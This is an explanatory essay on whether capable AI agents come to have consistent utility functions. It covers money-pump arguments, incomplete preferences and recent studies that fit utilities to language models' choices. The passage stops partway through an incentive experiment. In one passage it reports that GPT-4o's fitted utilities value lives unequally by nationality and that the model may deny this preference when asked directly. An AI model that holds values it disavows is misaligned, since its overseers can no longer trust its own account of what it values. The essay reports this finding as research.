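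The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this prediction in papers and talks from 2007 onwards. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that self-improving systems will have a drive to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He uses *drive* to mean a tendency that appears unless something explicitly counteracts it, and he expects this one in sufficiently advanced systems of any design.

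### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts with an agent looking for actions that serve its goal. It could rewrite its own software. A faster algorithm helps with every later task, so self-improvement serves almost any goal. But rewriting is risky, because an edit that slightly changed the agent's aims would affect everything it did afterwards. An agent that foresees this will want a detailed model of itself before it changes anything.

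While making the model, the agent may find that its goals are only implicit in an algorithm. It can also predict that later versions of itself will make their own edits, and those versions can serve its present goals only if they can tell what the goals are. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books but ends up burning them after a mutation or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist.

The agent may also find that its preferences are inconsistent, which wastes resources. A utility function helps with both problems because it specifies exactly what the agent wants and resolves conflicts between its goals, for example by determining how much chess a robot should give up to play checkers.

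Animals and companies face pressure towards consistency too, but only where a rival exploits a weakness. A machine that examines its own design can look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and repair those that don't take too many resources to fix. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, therefore describes rational systems as an "attracting surface", towards which self-improving systems of many designs will move.

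Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, defined a self-improving system as one that has formal models of its own program, programming language and hardware, and can change every part of itself. No such system existed at the time, though he knew of at least five groups trying to build one.

### Losing a cent at a time

Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home, which makes him vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose he has a ticket to the mountains and $10, and will pay one cent to swap any option for one he prefers. He pays a travel agent one cent to swap the mountains for Rome, another to swap Rome for staying at home, and a third to swap home for the mountains. He now has the ticket he started with and is three cents poorer. His preferences haven't changed, so the travel agent can repeat the trades. After 333 rounds Maurice has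 one cent left, which he spends on Rome, so he has paid $10 in total to make a swap that cost him one cent the first time.

An agent with a utility function can't fall into this trap, because no utility function fits preferences that run in a circle.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built a more general argument on examples like this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls Maurice's behaviour a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect and worse in none. In this case, the better strategy is to keep the first ticket. Yudkowsky's main example is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life and refuses a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save two more lives and keep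 $900,000 by reversing those choices. If no such rearrangement would help, his spending fits a single price per life, except for options too large for his remaining budget.

The argument also works if Robert values some lives more than others. Suppose he spends money to save both 10-year-olds and 70-year-olds. Either his spending fits some fixed exchange rate between their lives, or he could rearrange it to save more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

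Inconsistent attitudes to risk can lead to losses too. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Like the common answers to Allais's pair of choices, these preferences fit no utility function. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* turns them into a money pump. Two ten-sided dice will produce a number from 00 to 99, and a switch determines the payout. Setting A pays $1 million on 90 to 99, and setting B pays $5 million on 91 to 99. Before the roll, the agent pays a cent to move the switch from A to B.

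Somebody now rolls the die for the first digit. If it isn't a 9, the agent wins nothing on either setting. If it is a 9, A pays $1 million for certain and B has a 90% chance of paying $5 million, so the agent pays another cent to move the switch back to A. Either way, it would have more money if it had left the switch alone. This trap works only on an agent that doesn't plan. An agent that foresees the second payment won't make the first, and one that can stick to a plan will pay for B and leave the switch there.

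According to Arbital, any strong and general process of improvement will tend to remove such losses. The agent may notice them, its programmers may object to them, or a training process may reward behaviour that avoids them. Nobody has to know the theorems, as long as someone or some process detects and corrects particular losses.

Arbital limits the claim to how advanced agents will *appear* to humans, since perfect consistency takes too much computation. If a weakness is simple enough for a human to predict, a more capable agent should be able to find and repair it with little effort. Arbital allows exceptions. An inconsistency that never causes the agent a loss may not be worth repairing, and engineers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computers and preventing it from editing itself.

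### Fitting a function and storing one

Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and nobody offers him anything in between. His choices fit prices of $510,000 and $590,000 equally well. Yudkowsky points out that Robert may have no price in his head. He might find the idea of pricing a life offensive, and adjust his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else.

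Money-pump arguments therefore support the prediction that capable agents' *choices* will fit a utility function, but not the prediction that they will *store* one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, draws the same distinction and assesses only the claim about choices, because that claim is enough to predict what a system will do. The claim about storage needs separate support, and it matters to an engineer who hopes to read an agent's goals from its memory.

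One reason is that a stored function helps an agent deal with new situations. Suppose the delivery robot has only its instruction to take the fast road when the chance of a breakage is below 0.2. The city then opens a third road, with a 0.5 chance that the parcel arrives on time, a 0.45 chance that it is late and a 0.05 chance that it breaks. The instruction doesn't cover this road. A robot that stores the utilities of these outcomes, 1, 0.8 and 0, can work out that the new road is worth 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.86, which is more than the slow road's 0.8. It can evaluate any other road that leads to the same three outcomes in the same way.

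A stored function is also easier to pass on to a successor. If the robot had to design a drone to replace itself, a rule about roads would be useless, but the values it assigns to punctual, late and broken parcels would still apply. An agent that redesigns itself also needs some standard for telling improvements from mistakes. It can't just check that a new design behaves like the old one, because that would rule out improvements.

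But these benefits depend on having time to calculate. The mail sorter with a letter arriving every six seconds did best with a single reading procedure and no utility function. Omohundro describes a similar trade-off, in which a program with more memory can run faster by storing answers instead of working them out. At the extreme, the whole program becomes a lookup table. He also weighs the benefits of thinking against its drawbacks, so at some point acting has higher expected utility than thinking further. If an agent has a narrow and familiar task, the design that ranks highest by its own utility function may be a table of actions that doesn't contain the function.

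Omohundro mentioned an exception of this kind. If the utility function takes up a lot of storage, an agent might delete parts that it doesn't expect to use. He thought this was unlikely to matter much, but it could matter more for an agent with values as detailed as a person's.

A self-improving agent could consult its stored utility function only when it redesigns itself and act from faster habits the rest of the time, much as engineers can ship a trained network without its reward formula. The argument that agents will store a utility function is strongest for whatever part of an agent does the planning and redesigning. Even if Omohundro is right that capable agents will come to store one, someone who examined only the part that steers a robot might not find it.

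He also moves quickly from clarifying goals to representing them as *one* function. The robot that plays chess and checkers could keep a separate score for each game, with no rate of exchange between them. Its goals would be explicit but would leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, which raises the question of whether such an agent is bound to lose something.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

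Suppose an AI travel assistant is choosing a holiday. Let A be a week in the mountains, A⁺ the same week with free breakfasts, and B a week by the sea. The assistant prefers A⁺ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. Philosophers call this attitude a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, because an assistant that was indifferent between A and B would prefer A⁺ to B.

An agent with a preferential gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences. A function would have to give B the same value as both A and A⁺, even though A⁺ has a higher value than A.

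The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that such an agent must pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage assume completeness and are not about losses. *Dutch book* arguments describe bets that are certain to lose money, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, links dominated policies to a failure to maximise expected utility, but it also assumes complete and transitive preferences.

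An early source of the argument, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in economics. Thornley objects that Omohundro's derivation also overlooks completeness. It rules out circular preferences, but the travel assistant's preferences aren't circular and still don't fit a utility function.

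One money pump targets preferential gaps. The assistant starts with A⁺, and a salesman offers to swap it for B. The assistant has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The salesman then offers to swap B for A, and the assistant may accept again. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the mountains without the breakfasts, though it could have kept both.

At both steps, though, the assistant's preferences permit the swap without requiring it. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A⁺ for B, an assistant following this policy refuses to trade B for A, because it has already given up A⁺, which it prefers to A. It keeps B, which it never considered worse than A⁺, so it has lost nothing by its own preferences.

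If an agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices, the policy protects it from every money pump that relies on preferential gaps and never makes it act against its preferences, even in a longer series of trades. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z. The policy tells it to take Z, which would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, so both remaining options would be worse than the one it gave up. An agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

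Under this policy, an assistant's choices in any one series of trades can fit a utility function, but no single function of the three holidays fits all the choices it might make. An assistant that swaps A⁺ for B and then refuses to swap B for A behaves as if B were at least as good as A⁺ and better than A. On another day, it might start with B, swap it for A, and then swap A for A⁺. The first day's choices require u(B) ≥ u(A⁺), and the second day's require u(A) ≥ u(B). Together they make A at least as good as A⁺, which the assistant denies.

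Yudkowsky's argument about 10-year-olds and 70-year-olds has the same limit. It shows that if nobody could improve on a budget, that budget is consistent with some rate of exchange between the two groups. But Robert could use a different rate next year without wasting a life in either year's budget.

Bales suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds if the only question is how to model an agent's behaviour. He contrasts this with Thornley's question of whether an advanced agent will decide by maximising expected utility. The travel assistant doesn't decide that way, but needs a partial ranking and a memory of what it has turned down. It could store the ranking as two tables, one giving A⁺, A and B scores of 3, 2 and 1 and the other scores of 2, 1 and 3, and prefer one option to another only when it scores higher in both. This meets Omohundro's demand for explicit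 goals without giving the agent a single utility function.

The gap also weakens other parts of the case for expected utility. Thornley notes that the money pumps for the remaining axioms in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book all assume completeness. Bales adds that nobody has a true money pump for continuity in any case. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten chance of disaster, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be unwise, but each penny buys a little extra safety, so the agent doesn't suffer a certain loss.

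### How strong the pressure is

Even agents with circular preferences may have little reason to change. Bales points out that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because nobody exploits the circle or because voting has other advantages.

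Somebody can exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences only if they know about them, want to use them and have the right things to trade. A consistent agent can be exploited too, because people mostly take advantage of each other through lies, threats and better information, which work just as well on someone who satisfies all the axioms. Effort put into making an agent's preferences consistent might do more good elsewhere, for example in understanding the stock market.

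Calculating which action has the highest expected utility is also beyond any practical computer if the agent describes the world in fine detail. Some researchers argue that acting *as if* one had done the calculation is just as hard, since the agent's dispositions would have to contain the answer. Bales doesn't think this settles the matter, because agents can describe the world more coarsely or use approximations.

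His most interesting objection concerns successors, which Omohundro counted as a reason for writing a utility function down. Suppose Maurice designs a successor that consistently ranks home first, Rome second and the mountains last. This successor will pay to swap a mountain holiday for staying at home. Maurice prefers the mountains to home, so he would see it as paying for something worse. Every consistent ranking reverses or drops at least one of his preferences. An inconsistent agent therefore has no utility function to write down. To create one, it has to choose which of its preferences to give up, and it may prefer not to give up any.

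Greater intelligence could even make an agent less consistent, because a more intelligent agent notices more differences between outcomes and can have preferences about all of them, which gives it more chances to contradict itself. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, though he doesn't treat this as decisive. He concludes that improvement will probably push advanced AI systems towards expected utility, especially in situations that they meet often or where others could exploit them, but may not bring them very close to it.

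Writing for AI Impacts, Katja Grace defends a force of this kind in reply to Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function. Shah's twitching robot is already consistent, so it is under no pressure to change. But Grace expects an agent with conflicting preferences to face pressure to become more consistent and, as a result, more goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure applies only to creatures whose choices might thwart their own preferences.

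It is less obvious why such a creature would change its preferences in response to the pressure. Maurice has lost three cents, but he considered each of the three swaps an improvement. He favours every step even though he disfavours the whole series, so his preferences don't clearly give him a reason to change them. The pressure is easier to understand when it comes from outside. Programmers who have to pay for the circular trips will want to stop them, and a training process that rewards an agent for the money it has left will weaken whatever led to the swaps.

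But that kind of correction needn't produce a stored utility function. Training could remove wasteful habits one by one, making a network's choices more consistent without giving it a new representation of its goals. Omohundro's reasons for an agent to write down its goals apply only if the agent plans its own redesign.

### Other forms that capable minds might take

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed *shard theory*, which fits well with Turner's view that reward shapes habits. It treats an agent's values as a collection of influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in situations like those where training strengthened it. A delivery robot might have one shard that is active near cyclists and another that is active when it is running late. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues more broadly that humans and all other animals lack the consistency of an expected utility maximiser,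 and that deep learning is unlikely to produce it.

The evidence from animals doesn't count for much against Omohundro, because he predicted that self-editing machines would go further than evolution. He could also reply that when the robot is late and a cyclist is in front of it, it needs some way to decide between the two shards. If it decides inconsistently, it may waste time or endanger cyclists without gaining anything. But as the travel assistant shows, the robot can avoid waste without a fixed rate of exchange between everything it values.

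Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions overlook values with no common measure. A reader makes a related point about design in a comment on Anna Salamon's essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* Someone designing a vase wants it to be strong, light, cheap, large and beautiful. To use a standard optimiser, the designer has to combine these into a single score before seeing the results. In practice, people find out which trade-offs they will accept by comparing several vases. An agent that wrote down a utility function before making such comparisons would be committing itself to guesses.

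The AI researcher Abram Demski accepts that an agent's values should be consistent but questions whether they have to be a function of complete states of the world. No real agent can represent such a state, but it could assign values directly to events, such as "the parcel isn't on time", as long as each event's value is the average of the values of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If a parcel that isn't on time has a 0.75 chance of being merely late (worth 0.8) and a 0.25 chance of being broken (worth 0), the event is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6. Lateness can be divided in the same way into cases where the customer minds and cases where the customer doesn't, and the agent never has to reach a finest level. Its stored values would be consistent without being derived from utilities of whole worlds.

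Salamon asks whether the VNM agent is just one of several forms that minds can grow into. She uses the term for an agent with a fixed utility function that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. People who believe in expected utility practise it and get better at it, and perhaps the same would be true of people who believed in some other ideal. If so, an AI system that behaves like a VNM agent may be imitating what people have written about such agents, and its behaviour is weaker evidence that all capable minds end up that way.

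Her tentative example of another form is an economy, which becomes more powerful over time without having a fixed utility function. She credits Scott Garrabrant with the idea that an economy also violates independence. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each have $100 to spend on their town's summer festival, and Ann favours music while Ben favours fireworks. If there is some chance of a flood, Ann spends $60 on sandbags. If the summer then turns out dry, she has $40 left to Ben's $100, and the town gets mostly fireworks. The possibility of a flood has changed what the town "prefers" when there isn't one.

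Salamon admits that she knows of no mathematics showing how an economy could protect itself from invaders, thieves or people who want to corrupt its central bank. But she also doesn't know how a VNM agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its processor, so the two are about even on this point.

In a comment on the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that many kinds of values could survive reflection, including a wish to follow norms or to be helpful. But he expects competition to favour agents that care only about the distant future. Other things being equal, such agents will have more influence on that future, because they don't give anything up for the sake of other values.

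A reply to Byrnes questions whether capable agents would spread their own values by building successors. Suppose a mind wants only to map one branch of mathematics. Work in other branches might help, and constant supervision takes a lot of effort, so the mind may do best by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general and letting them work unsupervised. It would then have good reason to build successors with a different goal from its own.

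## Do language models' choices fit one utility function?

For a constructivist, a language model has a utility function if its preferences fit one, and researchers can test this by asking it questions. They can ask a model the same question many times in fresh conversations, and swap the order of the options to see whether the answer changes. The money-pump arguments suggest that more capable models should give more consistent answers, if improvement pushes AI systems towards expected utility.

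### How answers become numbers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders, which gave a probability that the model chooses one outcome over the other.

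They then fitted a *Thurstonian model* to these probabilities. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). Each time the language model compares two outcomes, both get a fresh draw and the higher one wins. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The fitting program looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

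Suppose we ask a language model about the delivery robot's three outcomes, and every variance is 0.5, so the square root of the sum of two variances is 1. The model chooses a late parcel over a broken one 97.7% of the time, and a parcel on time over a late one 69.1% of the time. Since Φ(2) = 0.977 and Φ(0.5) = 0.691, the gaps between the means are 2 and 0.5. If we set the mean for broken to 0, the mean for late is 2 and the mean for on time is 2.5. The fit then predicts the model's choices for the pair we haven't used. It should choose on time over broken 99.4% of the time, because Φ(2.5) = 0.994.

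The real tests do this on a larger scale. Researchers fit the means and variances to some of the pairs, then check whether the language model usually chooses the outcome with the higher mean in the remaining pairs. Guessing would be right half the time. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on pairs whose estimated means were close and on outcomes that had so far appeared in few comparisons.

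### Which axioms a forced choice can test

Pairwise choices test transitivity directly, since no set of means can reproduce a cycle like Maurice's. They can't test completeness this way, because the question doesn't offer "I can't compare these" as an answer. The travel assistant with no preference between the mountains and the sea would still have to choose a letter. Mazeika and colleagues take greater decisiveness as a sign of growing completeness, but an agent can be decisive about most pairs and have no basis for choosing in others.

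When models don't clearly favour either option, they often choose the same letter whichever option it stands for. GPT-4o tends towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this pattern represents indifference. They found that fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better when the choices are averaged over both orders of the options, which turns "always A" into an even split. This is good evidence that the pattern carries no information about the outcomes, but weaker evidence of indifference, because a model that couldn't compare the options would also need some arbitrary way of answering.

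The Thurstonian model can even fit choices that show a preferential gap. Suppose the mountain holiday A has mean 0, the same holiday with free breakfasts A⁺ has mean 0.2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The seaside holiday B has mean 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2. The fitted model then predicts that A⁺ beats A 92% of the time, while A⁺ beats B 52% of the time and A beats B 48% of the time. We would expect roughly these choices from the travel assistant. B's large variance suggests that B is unusual, but a researcher who looked only at the accuracy of the fit would miss it.

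Continuity and independence are about lotteries, so choices between outcomes presented as certain don't test them. The fitted numbers also mean something different from VNM utilities. In the parcel example, the language model's fitted value for late lies 80% of the way from broken to on time, the same position as the robot's VNM utility of 0.8. But the robot's number came from its indifference between a late parcel and a gamble, and the language model's came from how often its answers vary. If the language model always chose on time over late and late over broken, the fit could recover the order but not the sizes of the gaps, even if the model had definite preferences about gambles.

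### A ranking that improves with scale

Large models do well on these tests. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the probability of a cycle dropped below 1% for the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Held-out accuracy also rose with capability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long stretches of computer code.

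Their models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the basic result holds for newer ones. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The mean held-out accuracy over the 28 fits was 0.944, and the lowest was 0.889.

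The fitted utilities can also show how a model trades one outcome against another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving N people from each country, fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b for each, and found the numbers of people at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. Such results have made the method prominent because they suggest that training can leave a model with values that its makers never intended.

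### Small changes and swapped options

A utility function can predict choices accurately across 500 unrelated outcomes and still make mistakes about similar ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) bases its test on the principle that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer A⁺, an improved version of A, to B. If it prefers A⁺ to A and A to B, but B to A⁺, its preferences form a cycle.

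The researchers took outcomes from the earlier list and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a seven-step ladder by writing three weaker and three stronger versions, varying only the feature that made the outcome worth choosing. For example, a ladder might run from a ban on all foreign travel to a right to live anywhere. Human reviewers revised some of the ladders, GPT-5.5 checked them, and the researchers kept 100. They compared each step with the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves for each model, each showing one ladder's seven win rates against one statement. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one step to the next stronger one.

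Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures don't come from disagreement about which step is better.

The models did respond to the steps. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts a choice from the step number and the comparison statement. They tested it on pairs of held-out trials, one in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't. The formula assigned a higher probability of choosing the ladder statement to the first trial in 91.8% of pairs, but in only 66.4% when the step numbers were shuffled. A formula can therefore predict most choices even when many small comparisons go the wrong way.

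The pass rate is a severe and slightly odd measure. A change in one answer out of 20 can make a whole curve fail, even though a Thurstonian model allows for that kind of variation. But a model that makes the same choice at all seven steps passes without responding to the improvements at all. A model with a preferential gap would also pass if its answers stayed evenly split at every step. The table compares the pass rate with the share of curves that show a statistically significant trend in one direction.

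| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, reasoning off | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 before any chat training | 10.1% | 87.4% |

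Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate, the fewest significant trends, and a nearly flat average curve. Nemotron does well on both measures, so a model can respond to the steps and still keep them in order most of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with scale. GPT-5.4 passed less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed 60.0% of the time. Letting models reason before answering raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 sizes by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Given what the measure rewards, these results don't refute the earlier trend, but they do mean that a trend found with one list of outcomes may not carry over to a finer test on closely related outcomes.

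The pass rate also depended on the subject. Among models with reasoning on, 89% of curves about lives and species passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom did. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the text they learned from. If that is right, a model could have a fairly definite utility function for some subjects and nothing like one for others.

Results on moral choices are weaker still. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models say which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers divided the wrongs into six groups by severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 complete sets of choices for each model and 60 altogether. They turned reasoning off and read the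 probabilities of the two permitted answers directly, so the results contain no sampling error.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking in the weak sense that the language model favoured the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time. Only eight sets fitted one when the researchers required a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair. A general random utility model, which lets the ranking change from one choice to the next as long as each ranking is transitive, fitted 13 sets. The Thurstonian model is a special case of that model, so it can fit at most 13 sets exactly. The usual held-out test is more lenient because it checks only which option the fitted model favours, not whether its probabilities are right.

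Swapping the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of wrongs, Grok put physical harm at the top of its ranking in one order and second from the bottom in the other. Researchers usually deal with such effects by averaging over both orders, but averaging can create a ranking that wasn't there before. Suppose a model gives these probabilities that the first wrong is worse than the second:

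| Comparison | One order | Other order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounding against cheating | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Cheating against disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Wounding against disloyalty | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

With the options in one order, the answers rank wounding as worse than cheating, cheating as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than wounding. Switching the order reverses the cycle. Averaging the two sets of answers gives a consistent ranking, with wounding as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, but neither set supports that ranking.

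The real data showed a similar pattern. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and the random utility model, and their rankings were almost identical. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages fitted the random utility model, but none of its 12 separate sets did.

It is hard to tell how far this undermines the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found. They averaged over two orders of the same question, whereas the moral study also averaged over different wrongs, which gives more room for a false pattern. Averaging removes noise if order only breaks ties between outcomes that a model ranks about equally, but it hides the lack of a single ranking if order reverses firm answers. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested gave more consistent answers across both orders, which suggests that order only broke ties in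 most of their pairs, but the moral study shows that this can't be assumed elsewhere.

### Choices between gambles

A stable ranking, even a perfect one, isn't enough to give a VNM utility function, so Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a separate utility to each lottery and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. On the parcel scale of 0, 2 and 2.5, an even chance of the parcel arriving on time or broken should have a utility of 1.25. If every lottery's fitted utility equals this average, the fitted scale and the VNM scale agree.

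They found that the average error shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for events whose probabilities a model had to work out for itself. Across models, the correlation between this error and MMLU scores was −0.68. The utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, for example, was roughly the average over the possible candidates. Demski requires the values of events to average in this way.

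This is the study's best evidence for expected utility, but it shows only that capable models come closer to meeting the condition. Failure to meet it is also hard to interpret. Because the scale depends on how much answers vary, a model could satisfy all four axioms and still fail if its answers about gambles were more erratic than its answers about sure things.

"You receive a kayak" isn't an outcome in the VNM sense, because it doesn't specify most of what would make the kayak good or bad to have. Its utility should therefore depend on what the model expects to happen next. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 short scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad ending with given probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations more closely resembled a value function calculated from the endings. The match was much worse when the researchers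 made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied gambles alone. Twelve models, none of them reasoning before they answered, chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The researchers scored each investment by

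V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Since σ² + μ² is the expected square of the return, V is the expected value of x − βx², which makes x − βx² a VNM utility function for returns.

All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. With β = 0.003, they score 4.6 and 8.9, so the model takes the riskier one. With β = 0.011, they score 3.6 and 0.5, so it takes the safer one. The researchers could read the open-weight models' internal scores for each answer. For these models, the formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the gap between the two answers' internal scores.

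Buchanan and Foster also report scores for six axioms, but some of the scores measure something other than the VNM axiom of the same name. Their completeness score is the probability that a model gives one of the permitted answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other words, which doesn't show whether it can compare the investments. They tested continuity by moving gradually from one investment to another, rather than by mixing lotteries, and checking that the model passed through a point of indifference. Every model scored 1 on this test.

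Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1. The scores for "independence of irrelevant alternatives" were far lower, from 0.122 to 0.920. This condition requires the odds of choosing one investment over another to stay the same when somebody adds a third that is worse than both. VNM independence is about mixing the same lottery into two options, so an agent can satisfy it and still have odds that change with the available options. The low scores are evidence against treating a model's choice probabilities as a fixed measure of how strongly it prefers something, but not direct evidence against the VNM axioms.

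The good fit doesn't show that the models satisfy VNM independence either. The models saw only two summary numbers for each investment, not a list of possible returns with their probabilities. A model that traded return against risk could do well on this test and still violate independence when choosing between explicit lotteries.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four VNM axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across several model families and sizes. Those without reasoning often failed even basic requirements, which seems worse than the near-perfect transitivity in the investment study. The tasks probably explain some of the difference, since options described by two numbers are easier to compare consistently than the varied situations in a questionnaire.

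With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected money. It switched from a guaranteed amount to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout became larger. But when a prompt told it to act out fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the average payout. The fear prompt arguably gave the model a different utility function, and Tak and colleagues found that emotional prompts only modestly reduced its compliance with the axioms. The original function would still predict its choices badly, so a claim about a language model's utility function needs to specify the prompt as well as the model.

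### Estimating somebody else's utilities

Some assistants use a language model to estimate what their user would want. The user describes their tastes, the model puts a dollar value on various flights or hotels, and another program picks the best offer. These values are meant to reflect the user's preferences, so inconsistent answers would show that the model isn't using one stable estimate of those preferences, rather than that its own preferences are inconsistent.

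Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models two kinds of question about a user's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels. In the first, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, they presented two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The researchers assumed only that an offer's value is the item's value minus the price.

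Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for a direct flight and $220 for one with a stop, and both cost $200. The direct flight could then cost $80 more before the user became indifferent between them. If the model's average answer is $40 when asked for that increase, no set of dollar values fits both kinds of answer. Ford and colleagues also checked whether the difference a model gives when comparing two offers directly matches the sum of the differences it gives when comparing them through offers in between.

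They found large inconsistencies in all three domains, particularly between the two kinds of question. They compared averages over repeated calls, so random variation in single answers doesn't explain the result. An assistant that fits one utility function to such answers may choose differently depending on how its programmer worded the questions. Even a model that answers consistently can be wrong about what a person wants.

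### From answers to actions

Changing a number the robot uses can change the road it takes. If a language model's fitted utilities describe something that governs its behaviour, they should predict what it does outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues tested this modestly by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. In the largest models, the answer matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is a real connection, since the questions did not limit the model to two options. But the model was still answering a question about preferences, and it takes no effort to name one painting instead of another.

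Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferred outcomes work as incentives. They had each of their seven models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate texts from Chinese. They told the model that the task was a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promise.

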